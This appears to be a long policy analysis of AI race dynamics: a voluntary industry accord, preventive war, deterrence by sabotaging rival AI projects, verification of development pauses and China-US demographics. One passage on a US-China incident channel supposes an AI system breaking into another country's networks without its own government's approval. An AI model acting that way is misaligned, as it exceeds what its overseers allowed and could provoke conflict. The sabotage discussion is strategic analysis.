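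On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company is to set up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models pursue the aims their developers intended). An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outsider audits or evaluates them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, but its text says that turning these steps into law over time may make sense.

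The Accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Better safety work could still help. If every laboratory in his model raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the laboratories would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

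Gan's model does not measure how well audits work, and it may undervalue them. An auditor who found a serious fault could persuade a company to delay a system, even though the Accord sets no speed limit. Pacing also requires companies to know about each other's progress, and audits could provide that information. But the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so a company may learn little about whether its rivals are holding back.

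The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use these meetings to negotiate a common pace, but competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law. Gan notes that American guidance calls for judging joint work on standards case by case. He would treat agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that exempting the first kind from competition law would be harmless. The companies would also need a way to catch anyone who secretly sped up, because that company's chance of winning would rise while the others kept to the agreed pace.

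## What rival states can do before a lead becomes decisive

A state that is falling behind in AI can attack the leader, sabotage its work or negotiate limits that bind both of them. Each option gets worse as the lead grows, so the state has a reason to act early. Agreements between states are harder to enforce than agreements between companies, because no court can make the United States or China comply.

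### Why an expected shift in power can cause war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states could nearly always find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they sometimes fight anyway, one of which is that states hide what they know. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew how good its army had become but could not prove it without giving away its plans. AI could cause similar disagreements because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it like missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise.

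The other reason applies even when both states have the same information. A rising state may sincerely promise to treat its rival fairly, since the promise could avert a war, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise once it is much stronger and will gain by breaking it. The declining state foresees this and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and a war that starts this way is a preventive war.

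Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them. If they fight now, the declining state has a 50% chance of winning all of it. Once its rival has superhuman AI, that chance will fall to 5%. Each side loses 30 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now is therefore worth 50 − 30 = 20 to the declining state. Fighting later would be worth 5 − 30 = −25, so by then it would rather give in, and its rival could keep everything.

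War now is also worth 20 to the rival, so any split that gives each side more than 20 is better for both than war. But the declining state can't count on getting its share later, so it attacks.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and rapid. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45%, fighting later would still be worth 15, and its rival would have to offer at least that much. Handing over another 5 today would make up the difference. If the chance fell to 5%, the rival would have to hand over 20 today, in a form it could not take back, and it might have nothing suitable. An intelligence explosion could produce a shift of this kind. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, which would remove the problem, but the declining state would need that reassurance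 before the system existed.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons to superintelligence and considers the commitment problem more important. But a state won't fight to prevent a shift it doesn't expect. Suppose the two states would split the 100 equally without a shift. Waiting is then worth 50 times the chance that the shift never comes, so the declining state attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than 60% likely. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experience of it, which makes an early preventive war less likely.

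### What nuclear weapons change

Now suppose that war costs each side 90 instead of 30.

| Declining state's choice | War costs 30 | War costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now, with a 50% chance of winning | 20 | −40 |
| Fight later, with a 5% chance of winning | −25 | −85 |
| Give in later and get nothing | 0 | 0 |

If war has a cost of 90, the declining state does better to wait, even if it expects to lose everything in dispute. The choice changes at a cost of 50. Nuclear weapons push the cost far above 50 because they destroy cities and people that were never part of the dispute. In Powell's version of the calculation, war destroys only part of the prize. Even if it destroyed 90%, fighting now would be worth 5 and waiting only 0.5, so the state would still attack. Nuclear deterrence therefore depends on each side having much more to lose than what is in dispute.

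A decisive strategic advantage would threaten those other things too. If the declining state's leaders expected a dominant rival to overthrow them or destroy their country, and valued that outcome at −60, waiting would be worse than war now, at −40, and they would attack despite the nuclear danger. The claim that superhuman AI will bring total dominance therefore makes war more likely if rivals believe it, whether or not it is true.

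History gives some reason to expect restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, even though China had no nuclear weapons until 1964. Attacking either of today's leading AI powers would be far more dangerous. As a counterexample, Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby.

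An attacker might also hope to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, assuming that neither side would want a full nuclear war. In the example, suppose the attacker loses 10 if the conflict stays limited and 90 if it escalates, and the attack has the same 50% chance of success as a war. The expected loss is below 50 as long as the chance of escalation is below 50%. Few governments would accept a risk anywhere near that high, but the calculation shows why a limited attack is more tempting than an invasion.

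Katzke and Futerman think a state can race towards superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't realise what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. The first condition contradicts the reason for racing, and they think the project's scale makes secrecy nearly impossible. If rivals think they can win, the race is close and the leader can't be sure of victory.

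### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. Rivals would have a motive for sabotage whether or not the leader could control its AI, since a controlled system would threaten them and an uncontrolled one would endanger every country. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers.

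To keep the arrangement stable, the paper also suggests that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

A state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI must act before the AI becomes too powerful to stop, so it has to recognise early enough that this point is near. Nuclear deterrence is different because it relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. An intelligence explosion that came from better software could happen in the same buildings where ordinary research was done the month before. If developers held back their best models, rivals would need spies or inspectors to find out about them. In the earlier example of an accelerating software explosion, the leader reached the limits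 of software in less than three months, which would leave a government little time to confirm a report and agree on a response.

Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful at present, because the companies closest to superhuman AI use the same chips to serve customers and do research. Hendrycks and colleagues treat preparing cyberattacks as a well-defined technical task, but even they count watching rival projects and deciding when to act among the hard, open-ended problems.

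Whether sabotage would work depends partly on timing. Spoiling a training run delays the finished model. Once the model exists, destroying the data centre is much less useful, because the developer can copy the trained parameters elsewhere. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive.

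Even a successful attack may delay a rival only briefly. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, destroying half of it sets the developer back by about six months, which is roughly the present American lead over China. Destroying the factories that make replacement chips would cause a longer delay. The victim could also strike back at the attacker's data centres, leaving both countries with less compute and the lead much the same. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks alone could stop a rival's programme, and specialists disagree. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whom they cite, think mutual sabotage probably won't work.

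Covert sabotage is less likely than an air strike to start a war, since the victim may mistake it for an ordinary fault. But a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and a state that reveals how it could break into a rival's systems helps the rival fix them. An air strike is a clearer but more dangerous threat. Moving data centres away from cities would reduce the deaths from a strike, which makes the threat more believable but could also make governments more willing to carry it out.

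Sabotage might also reward whichever side acts first. Fearon shows that a large enough advantage from striking first can make every peaceful settlement unstable. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, each has a 70% chance of winning it all if it attacks first and 30% if its rival does, and each loses 15 by fighting. Each state then needs at least 70 − 15 = 55 to accept peace, so no split satisfies both. If each loses 30 by fighting, each needs only 40, and peace is possible. Nuclear submarines weaken the incentive to strike first because they survive a first strike. A state's ability to sabotage AI may not survive one, especially if it depends on AI systems that the rival can disable. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, and thinks they mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

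Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI. Both governments might be more willing to fight if they saw an intelligence explosion under way. The threat of sabotage therefore seems least credible while the leader's work looks ordinary, which is also when sabotage would be most effective.

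### Taiwan

Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Unlike a distant data centre, the island already gives the United States and China something to fight over. If China expected American AI to make a later conflict over Taiwan unwinnable, it would face the commitment problem described above.

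Stopping Taiwan's chip production would hurt the United States more than China if American companies buy most of the chips and export controls already limit what China can get. But the effect would be slow, so attacking Taiwan is a poor way to stop a system that is months from completion. If American compute would otherwise double every six months, then six months without new chips would leave American developers with half the compute they would have had, and a year would leave them with a quarter. They would also keep all their existing chips, which might be enough for a software explosion that had already begun.

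Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own advanced chips so that it depends less on Taiwan. New factories would protect American supplies, but they take years to build. If China thought the factories would make the United States less vulnerable, it might have another reason to act before they opened.

### What an agreement would have to check

Rival states could instead agree to stop or slow AI development before either gains a decisive lead. Each would still gain by cheating, so the commitment problem remains, and each would need to check what the other was doing. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describes an agreement in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research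 that made powerful AI cheaper to train, and let rivals verify all of this.

Some of these checks are easier than they sound. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett also thinks so few researchers can advance the best systems that a rival would notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. Smuggled chips and chips in military sites are harder to find. If inspectors could not trust the devices that monitor a data centre, the two countries might have to switch off its chips and let each other confirm that the power was off.

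Research is harder to restrict than chips. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a system takes 100,000 chips today, then in two years an equally long training run could produce the same ability with about 11,000 chips at the low rate and fewer than 30 at the high rate. A limit on compute would soon be useless unless governments also slowed research. They could interview researchers regularly, but that would achieve much less once AI did the research.

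Barnett therefore thinks governments should act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. After that, no state could prove that it had deleted every copy, and inspectors would have to check how people use even small groups of chips.

### How long an agreement could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, a follower racing at full speed needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion of the leader's discoveries, and it has fewer of them left to copy as it gets closer.

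In a simplified version with a steady pace of research, the follower starts 100 points behind the leader. At first it closes about 17 points a month, 13 by learning from the leader and between 3 and 4 through its own research. It would catch up in six months at that pace, but it learns less from the leader each month. After six months it is still 31 points behind, and it needs another six to close the rest.

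Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, uses them as inputs to the model, and calculates how much diffusion they imply. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months or less.

Under the agreement, both countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, and each pays for monitoring. If monitors catch one country cheating in time, the other resumes development and both race. The follower's payoffs are 2.5 if both countries comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. If it has a 32% chance of being caught, its expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying, so that chance is just enough to deter it.

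A pause becomes harder to monitor over time because both countries' stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that starts cheating later has more compute, so it needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level. In Gan's example, this catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. Monitors then have less time to detect cheating, so they must work more intensively to keep the same 32% chance of detecting it. Each country values complying at 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept monitoring that costs it more than that. The cost reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months.

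The next table gives the last month in which both countries would still agree to continue, depending on how long the leader needs to restart after detecting cheating.

| Cost of monitoring | Restart at once | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gan's example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | No agreement | No agreement | No agreement |

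At half the cost, the agreement still holds at month 31.8. The model does not apply after that date, because Gan's pause lasts 36 months and would end before a cheating state could catch up.

A 32% chance of detection deters a government that weighs gains and losses as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for in this example.

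The model also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that monitors never raise a false alarm, and that a cheating leader would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. A treaty that also limited purchases of new chips should therefore last longer.

Agreements are harder to sustain between more equal rivals. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the two countries would never agree to pause unless monitoring were cheaper. If the countries also promised to do equally good safety research and could verify it, Gan's original agreement would last 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

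Gan assigns values to survival and control without evidence to guide them, and the dates depend heavily on how dangerous the countries think a race would be. In one version, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart it isn't credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous. The agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the race carries a 28% risk, the countries gain less from a pause and the agreement fails almost immediately.

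Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader during the pause, but the leader would then restart and still reach the final level of AI first. Cheating benefits the follower only if it can do something decisive with a temporary lead. If the doubts about quick economic or military dominance are right, cheating is less tempting and an agreement should be easier to keep.

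### A five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, proposes a much longer pause. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities. Each country's research is open to the other.

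Five years is more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's example. The comparison is rough because Gan's pause begins earlier, before AI matches the best human scientists. In his model, research with the same compute runs ten times as fast once AI reaches that level. Anyone who cheated in 2035 could therefore probably gain ground much faster, and Plan A's inspections would have to be much cheaper or better than the monitoring Gan assumes.

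By 2035 both countries would have models that could automate AI research, which Barnett considers the hardest situation to control. Even at his lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, five years of unrestricted research would cut a requirement of 100,000 chips to about 400. Plan A's open research is meant to prevent such work from continuing in secret, but inspectors would also have to watch how each country used its existing models.

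Inspection can make a country less secure. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a state to attack. For example, inspectors who count the chips in a data centre also learn where to attack it. Gan does not include this danger in the monitoring costs. The danger would matter less if both countries believed that sabotage could not give the attacker a lasting advantage.

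### Whether China is racing

China would have less reason to accept a pause if it were determined to reach superhuman AI first. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is, and they do not find the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if their government sees regulation as helping China.

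Most of China's best models are also open-weight, an odd choice for a country seeking a monopoly. But this is only limited evidence that China isn't seeking one, because a company that is behind can use free models to win customers and could keep a later, stronger one secret.

Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". China also spends heavily on AI and chips, and its developers have stayed within about half a year of the Americans. But a country that wanted only economic growth and a modern army would do the same. Public evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, although Barnett's point about the small number of top researchers suggests that a large one would be hard to hide.

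On the best reading of this evidence, China is competing hard in AI but has not visibly committed to reaching superintelligence first. American policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Even knowing China's present aims would not remove the commitment problem, because a government can change its aims once it has the power to pursue new ones.

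### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss these dangers directly. After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The next exchange is due by November. China's statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters.

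An incident channel could help if one country's AI system broke into the other's networks without its own government's approval, because that government could explain what had happened before the other treated the break-in as an attack. The channel would help less with deliberate cheating. To address that, the two countries would have to agree on what to limit and let each other's inspectors into data centres, including some that their armed forces use.

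## How population change is altering the balance between the great powers

The number of people who can work, pay taxes and serve in the armed forces changes slowly, and demographers can predict it fairly well, because everyone who will be 25 or older in 2050 is already alive. Population change will probably weaken China relative to the United States by 2050, but most of the effect will come after 2035, and China has several ways to reduce it.

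The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable without migration. It is slightly above two because some children die before adulthood and slightly more boys than girls are born. The working-age population usually means everyone aged 15 to 64, whether or not they have a job. The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people aged 65 or over per 100 people of working age.

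### The latest figures

The UN Population Division still lists its 2024 population projections as the latest, although the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected a new revision in July 2026 (*Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand*, 2026).

Most of the population figures and dependency ratios below come from compilations of UN data: *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, Worldometer's *Most populous countries*, and the country profiles *China* and *United States of America*. The fertility rates come from MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026). The projections for Japan and Russia are based on the losses up to 2054 given in South China Morning Post's *China’s population facing largest absolute population loss, UN says* (2024). India's projected population comes from Population Reference Bureau's *Highlights from the 2024 World Population Data Sheet* (2024), and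 Italy's ratios come from Fleck's *The Growing Burden of Old-Age Dependency* (2026). The 2050 ratios for India and Japan come from Voronoi's *The Number of Retirees per 100 Workers by 2050*. They count working age from 20 instead of 15, which makes them somewhat higher.

| Power | Population in 2026 (millions) | Projection (millions) | Fertility rate in 2026 | Old-age dependency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
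| China | 1,413 | 1,260 in 2050 | 1.03 | 22 in 2026, 52 in 2050 |
| United States | 349 | 381 in 2050 | 1.62 | 29 in 2026, 38 in 2050 |
| Russia | 143 | About 135 in 2054 | 1.47 | 28 in 2026 |
| India | 1,477 | Nearly 1,700 in 2050 | 1.93 | 11 in 2026, 23 in 2050 (from age 20) |
| Japan | 122 | About 103 in 2054 | 1.23 | 81 in 2050 (from age 20) |
| European Union | About 450 | Past its peak in Germany, Italy and Spain, growing in France | 1.22 (Italy) to 1.64 (France) | Italy: 41 in 2026, 70 in 2050 |

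The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) shows which European populations have peaked. All six powers have fertility rates below 2.1. The American population is still growing because of immigration, and India's because so many Indians are young enough to have children.

National statistics show that both China and the United States have fewer people than the UN projected. In 2026 China's health commission put the population at 1.405 billion, according to Global Times' *China to maintain status as one of world's most populous nations* (2026), about 8 million below the figure in the table. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the American population at 342.6 million in July, more than 6 million below the UN figure. The American shortfall is larger than China's in percentage terms.

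China's births have fallen especially fast. The political economist Nicholas Eberstadt reports in *China's Coming Population Crash Scrambles the Global Balance of Power* (2026) that China had 7.92 million births in 2025, less than half the number in 2016. If that pattern continued, 100 Chinese women of childbearing age would have only 43 daughters and 18 granddaughters.

Even China's latest slump in births will hardly change the size of its workforce before 2050. The country had 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, compared with the 6.2 the UN had projected, a shortfall of about 840,000 births. If the shortfall stayed the same every year until 2035, China would have about 9 million fewer people of working age in 2050, out of a projected 745 million. The effect would be much larger later in the century, because the missing children would have had children of their own by then.

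### What "demographic instability" can mean

People use the phrase "demographic instability" for several different problems, and no great power has all of them to the same degree.

A shrinking workforce is mainly a problem for China, Japan, Russia and much of the European Union. According to World Trade Scanner's *India vs. China Working Age Populations (2024–2050)* (2025), the UN projects that China's working-age population will fall from 984 million in 2024 to 930 million in 2035 and 745 million in 2050, so more than three quarters of the loss comes after 2035. *Russia Population Pyramid (2026)* shows that the working-age share of Russia's population has fallen from 72.1% in 2010 to 64.9% now. The American working-age population should grow by about 4% between 2026 and 2050.

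Pension and care costs are rising in all the great powers, but from very different levels. Japan and Italy will have the heaviest burdens in 2050. China's burden is still lighter than America's but is growing much faster. In *Population, Power, and Security*, Montoya, Atkinson and colleagues expect China's old-age dependency ratio to pass America's in 2036. If children are also counted as dependants, China would not pass the United States until 2046, because it has so few children.

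China may also find these costs harder to pay. Emma Zang explains in *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?* that much of the burden falls on local governments, which are deep in debt and have lost income from land sales. Rural and informal workers often lack a decent pension, so their families have to support them. As more people grow up without siblings or cousins, fewer relatives will be available to help.

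A large young population without work is a different danger, and India is the most exposed of these powers. Its working-age population will grow by 144 million between 2024 and 2050, or about 5.5 million a year. These people will make India richer if they find productive jobs, but they could become a source of unrest if they don't. China has a similar problem even though its workforce is about to shrink. Zang expects youth unemployment of 15% to 19% in 2026, because graduates want office jobs while many vacancies are in factories and services.

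Migration creates political pressure mainly in the United States and the European Union, where immigrants fill jobs but voters disagree about how many to admit. After 2033, immigration will be the only source of American population growth, according to Montoya and colleagues, so a restrictive policy could remove much of the country's demographic advantage. China has almost no net migration. To replace the workers it will lose by 2050, it would have to admit about nine million working-age people every year, far more than any country admits now.

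### How a smaller workforce affects output

Economists often estimate the effect of a smaller workforce with a production function, an equation that relates a country's output to its workers and capital. A standard version is

Y = A × K^0.35 × L^0.65

In the production function Y = A × K^0.35 × L^0.65, Y is output, A is productivity, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers. The exponent 0.65 is labour's share of income. If the workforce shrinks by 1% a year and capital stays fixed, output grows about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly than it would with a stable workforce. After 25 years, output is 0.99^(25 × 0.65), or about 85%, of what it would otherwise have been.

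Holding capital fixed probably understates the loss. With fewer people to use new machines and offices, companies have less reason to build them. In the simplest long-run growth model, capital eventually shrinks at the same rate as the workforce, and output falls by the full 1% a year. The loss after 25 years would then approach 22%.

China's projected decline, a little over 1% a year, is close to this example. The next table applies the equation to the UN's projections for 2026 to 2050, with capital and productivity held fixed, so it shows only the effect of population change.

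| Change from 2026 to 2050 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age population | −25% | +4% |
| Total output | −17% | +2% |
| Total population | −11% | +9% |
| Output per person | −7% | −6% |

China's output falls by about 19% relative to America's. To offset that, China's productivity would have to grow about 0.9 percentage points a year faster than America's until 2050. That is possible for a country that still has better technology to adopt, but it would only maintain China's current relative position, and overtaking the United States would require even faster growth.

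The calculation treats everyone aged 15 to 64 as equally productive and equally likely to work. Montoya and colleagues cite evidence from rich countries that ageing also slows productivity growth, which would make the loss larger. But a 60-year-old engineer who delays retirement adds more to output than a 16-year-old still at school.

### Counting heads and subtracting costs

In many measures of national power, a larger population raises a country's score. The Composite Index of National Capability, which political scientists have used for decades, averages a country's shares of the world's total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. The Lowy Institute's power index also includes population, though its *Working-age population forecast 2050* indicator has a weight of only 1.2%.

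The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that measures such as total GDP exaggerate the power of large, poor countries. A billion people produce a great deal, but they also need food, policing and health care, and a state can use only what is left over. His main historical example is 19th-century China, which had a larger economy than Britain but still lost wars to it.

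Suppose one country has a billion people who each produce $2,000 a year, and another has 50 million who each produce $40,000. Each country produces $2 trillion a year. If it costs $1,500 a year to keep a person alive, the large country has $500 billion left and the small one has over $1.9 trillion, nearly four times as much.

Nobody has good figures for these costs across many countries and centuries, so Beckley instead multiplies total output by output per person. In the example, this measure makes the small country 20 times as powerful, so it can exaggerate the difference. The scores also depend heavily on how economists convert currencies. At market exchange rates, China's economy is roughly two thirds the size of America's, and its score is about a tenth of America's. If economists adjust for lower prices in China, its economy is about 30% larger than America's and its score is about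 40% of America's.

The choice of measure matters less for the effect of ageing. On Beckley's formula, the changes in the table lower China's power relative to the United States by about 19%, the same as for total output, because ageing lowers output per person by almost the same amount in both countries. The loss is larger if we directly subtract the cost of supporting children and people over 65. If each of them costs 30% of what an average person of working age produces, support would rise from 13% to 21% of output in China and from 17% to 19% in the United States. China's remaining output would then fall by about 24% relative to that of the United States.

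### Eberstadt's case and the replies

Eberstadt thinks China may have lost its chance of global primacy because of population decline. Besides the shrinking workforce, he stresses how old the population will be. Its median age should reach about 52 by 2050, higher than in any country so far, and nearly one person in three will be 65 or older. The number of people aged 18 to 23, from whom the army recruits, will fall by more than half. He also wonders whether a country of one-child families would accept heavy casualties.

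The decline in recruits is probably the weakest part of this case. About four million boys were born in China in 2025, twice the number of people now serving in its armed forces. Montoya and colleagues expect the decline to have little near-term effect on the army's size or readiness, because the army needs relatively few recruits and many young people are unemployed.

The economist Noah Smith disputes the timing in *China's demographics will be fine through mid-century*. He argues that China will age gently until about 2050, when its large millennial generation begins to retire, and that it can compensate in the meantime. The UN's projections support him for about the next ten years. After that they fit Eberstadt's view better, since they show the working-age population falling by a fifth between 2035 and 2050.

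Education could offset much of the loss. The share of young Chinese in higher education rose from 7.6% in 2000 to 53.8% in 2019, and by 2018 China was awarding nearly as many science and engineering doctorates a year as the United States. The people who will retire over the next 25 years had much less schooling than those who will replace them. If each extra year of schooling raises a worker's output by about 10%, a common rule of thumb, the average Chinese worker would need about three more years of schooling by 2050 to make up for a 25% smaller workforce. That is a large increase, and Montoya and colleagues warn that the quality of Chinese universities is uneven. Extra schooling also adds little if graduates can't find work that uses it.

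Better health would make longer careers possible. Life expectancy in China has risen from about 72 years in 2000 to 78, against 79 in the United States, and people in China lose fewer healthy years to illness and disability than Americans do. China has begun to raise its low retirement ages, and men's will rise from 60 to 63 by 2040. Later retirement would add workers without changing the UN's working-age figures, which already include everyone up to 64. But Zang points out that the reform mainly affects city workers with formal jobs. It may also keep grandmothers from looking after children, which could reduce births further.

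China also hopes to raise productivity through better technology, including AI and robots. Zang expects the economy to grow by 3.5% to 4% in 2026, so ageing has slowed China's growth without stopping it. She doubts that the government can afford to invest in productivity, expand welfare and encourage births all at once.

Eberstadt replies that China's competitors can use all these remedies too. This is a good point about relative power, but China has more room to improve on some of them. Nearly 90% of young Americans already enter higher education, compared with 53.8% of young Chinese by the same measure, so the United States can gain less from expanding it. On balance, ageing will make it harder for China to overtake the United States, but whether it does will depend more on productivity than on the number of workers.

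### Whether ageing makes war less likely

The political scientist Mark Haas argued in *A Geriatric Peace?* (2007) that ageing would restrain the great powers. Pensions and health care would compete with defence for money, slower growth would leave less to spend, and armies would have to spend more on people and less on weapons. Because the United States was ageing more slowly than most of its rivals, he expected it to remain the strongest power.

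Haas later joined Deborah Jordan Brooks, Stephen Brooks and Brian Greenhill to compare countries' age structures with their records of conflict. *The Demographic Transition Theory of War* (2018) found that young societies were the most prone to conflict and old ones the least. If the pattern holds, China should become less likely to start a war as it ages.

It is hard to know whether age itself explains the pattern, because until recently nearly all societies with very old populations were rich democracies, and many of them relied on American protection. No authoritarian great power has ever had a median age of 52. Russia, the closest case, had a median age close to 40 when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. One war doesn't refute a statistical tendency, but it shows that an ageing population does not reliably restrain a nuclear-armed government.

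The evidence that ageing takes money from defence is also mixed. Montoya and colleagues note that China has scaled back large infrastructure projects abroad and favours investments with a clearer return. They link this partly to ageing, but slower growth and bad loans would have had a similar effect. China raised its official defence budget by about 7% a year between 2022 and 2025. But its old-age dependency ratio is still only 22, so the costs Haas described have mostly not arrived.

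### Whether an expected decline makes war more likely

In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that a rising power is most dangerous when it expects its rise to end, because it may try to take what it wants while it still can. Their main examples are Germany in 1914, which feared Russia's growing strength, and Japan in 1941, which had little time left to act after the United States cut off its oil. They think China is in a similar position because of its ageing population, slowing economy and increasingly hostile neighbours, and they expected the danger to be greatest in the 2020s. Montoya and colleagues also mention that China might move against Taiwan before its demographic problems get worse.

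One objection is that Brands and Beckley mostly look at powers that did go to war. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power was losing ground to others, and found that the declining power reduced its commitments in at least 11. The Soviet Union withdrew from Eastern Europe in 1989 without fighting to keep it. Brands and Beckley could reply that most of these powers were long established, whereas their theory concerns powers that were still rising and had unfulfilled ambitions.

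The timing of China's decline is a more serious difficulty, because the shifts in power that tempt states into preventive war are large and rapid. Germany and Japan, for example, expected to lose ground within a few years. China's working-age population will fall by less than 2% between 2026 and 2030, which lowers output by only a little over 1% in the equation above. Between 2035 and 2040 it will fall by nearly 8%, which lowers output by about 5%. Population alone gives China very little reason to fight in the 2020s and somewhat more in the 2030s.

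The theory also requires China's leaders to believe that they are running out of time. In public they don't talk that way. Lei Haichao, who runs the health commission, said in 2026 that China would have a relatively abundant supply of labour for the foreseeable future. Officials have reasons to reassure the public, so his statement is weak evidence of what they think privately.

The two theories can both be right about different periods. An ageing China might have less money for war in 2050 and still be tempted to use force in the 2030s, before the costs of ageing rise. But that temptation depends on China expecting its chances of success to fall. If it expects its missiles and ships to improve faster than those of the United States and Taiwan, it has a reason to wait even as its workforce shrinks.

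## How advanced AI would change the importance of population

A shrinking workforce lowers a country's output because people do most of its work. If AI and robots could do that work, output would depend less on the number of people and more on compute, electricity and machines, which a country can add much faster than it can add people. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* points out that nobody can double the human population in a year, whereas OpenAI's spending on compute roughly doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

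A country's effective labour is then H + M, where H is the number of human workers and M is the number of AI worker-equivalents. One worker-equivalent is enough AI to do what one person does in a working year. If M is zero, losing 1% of the human workers lowers effective labour by 1%. The same loss lowers it by 0.5% if M equals H, and by 0.1% if M is nine times H. With labour's share of income at 65%, as in the calculation of China's losses from ageing, output falls by 0.65%, 0.33% and 0.07% in the three cases.

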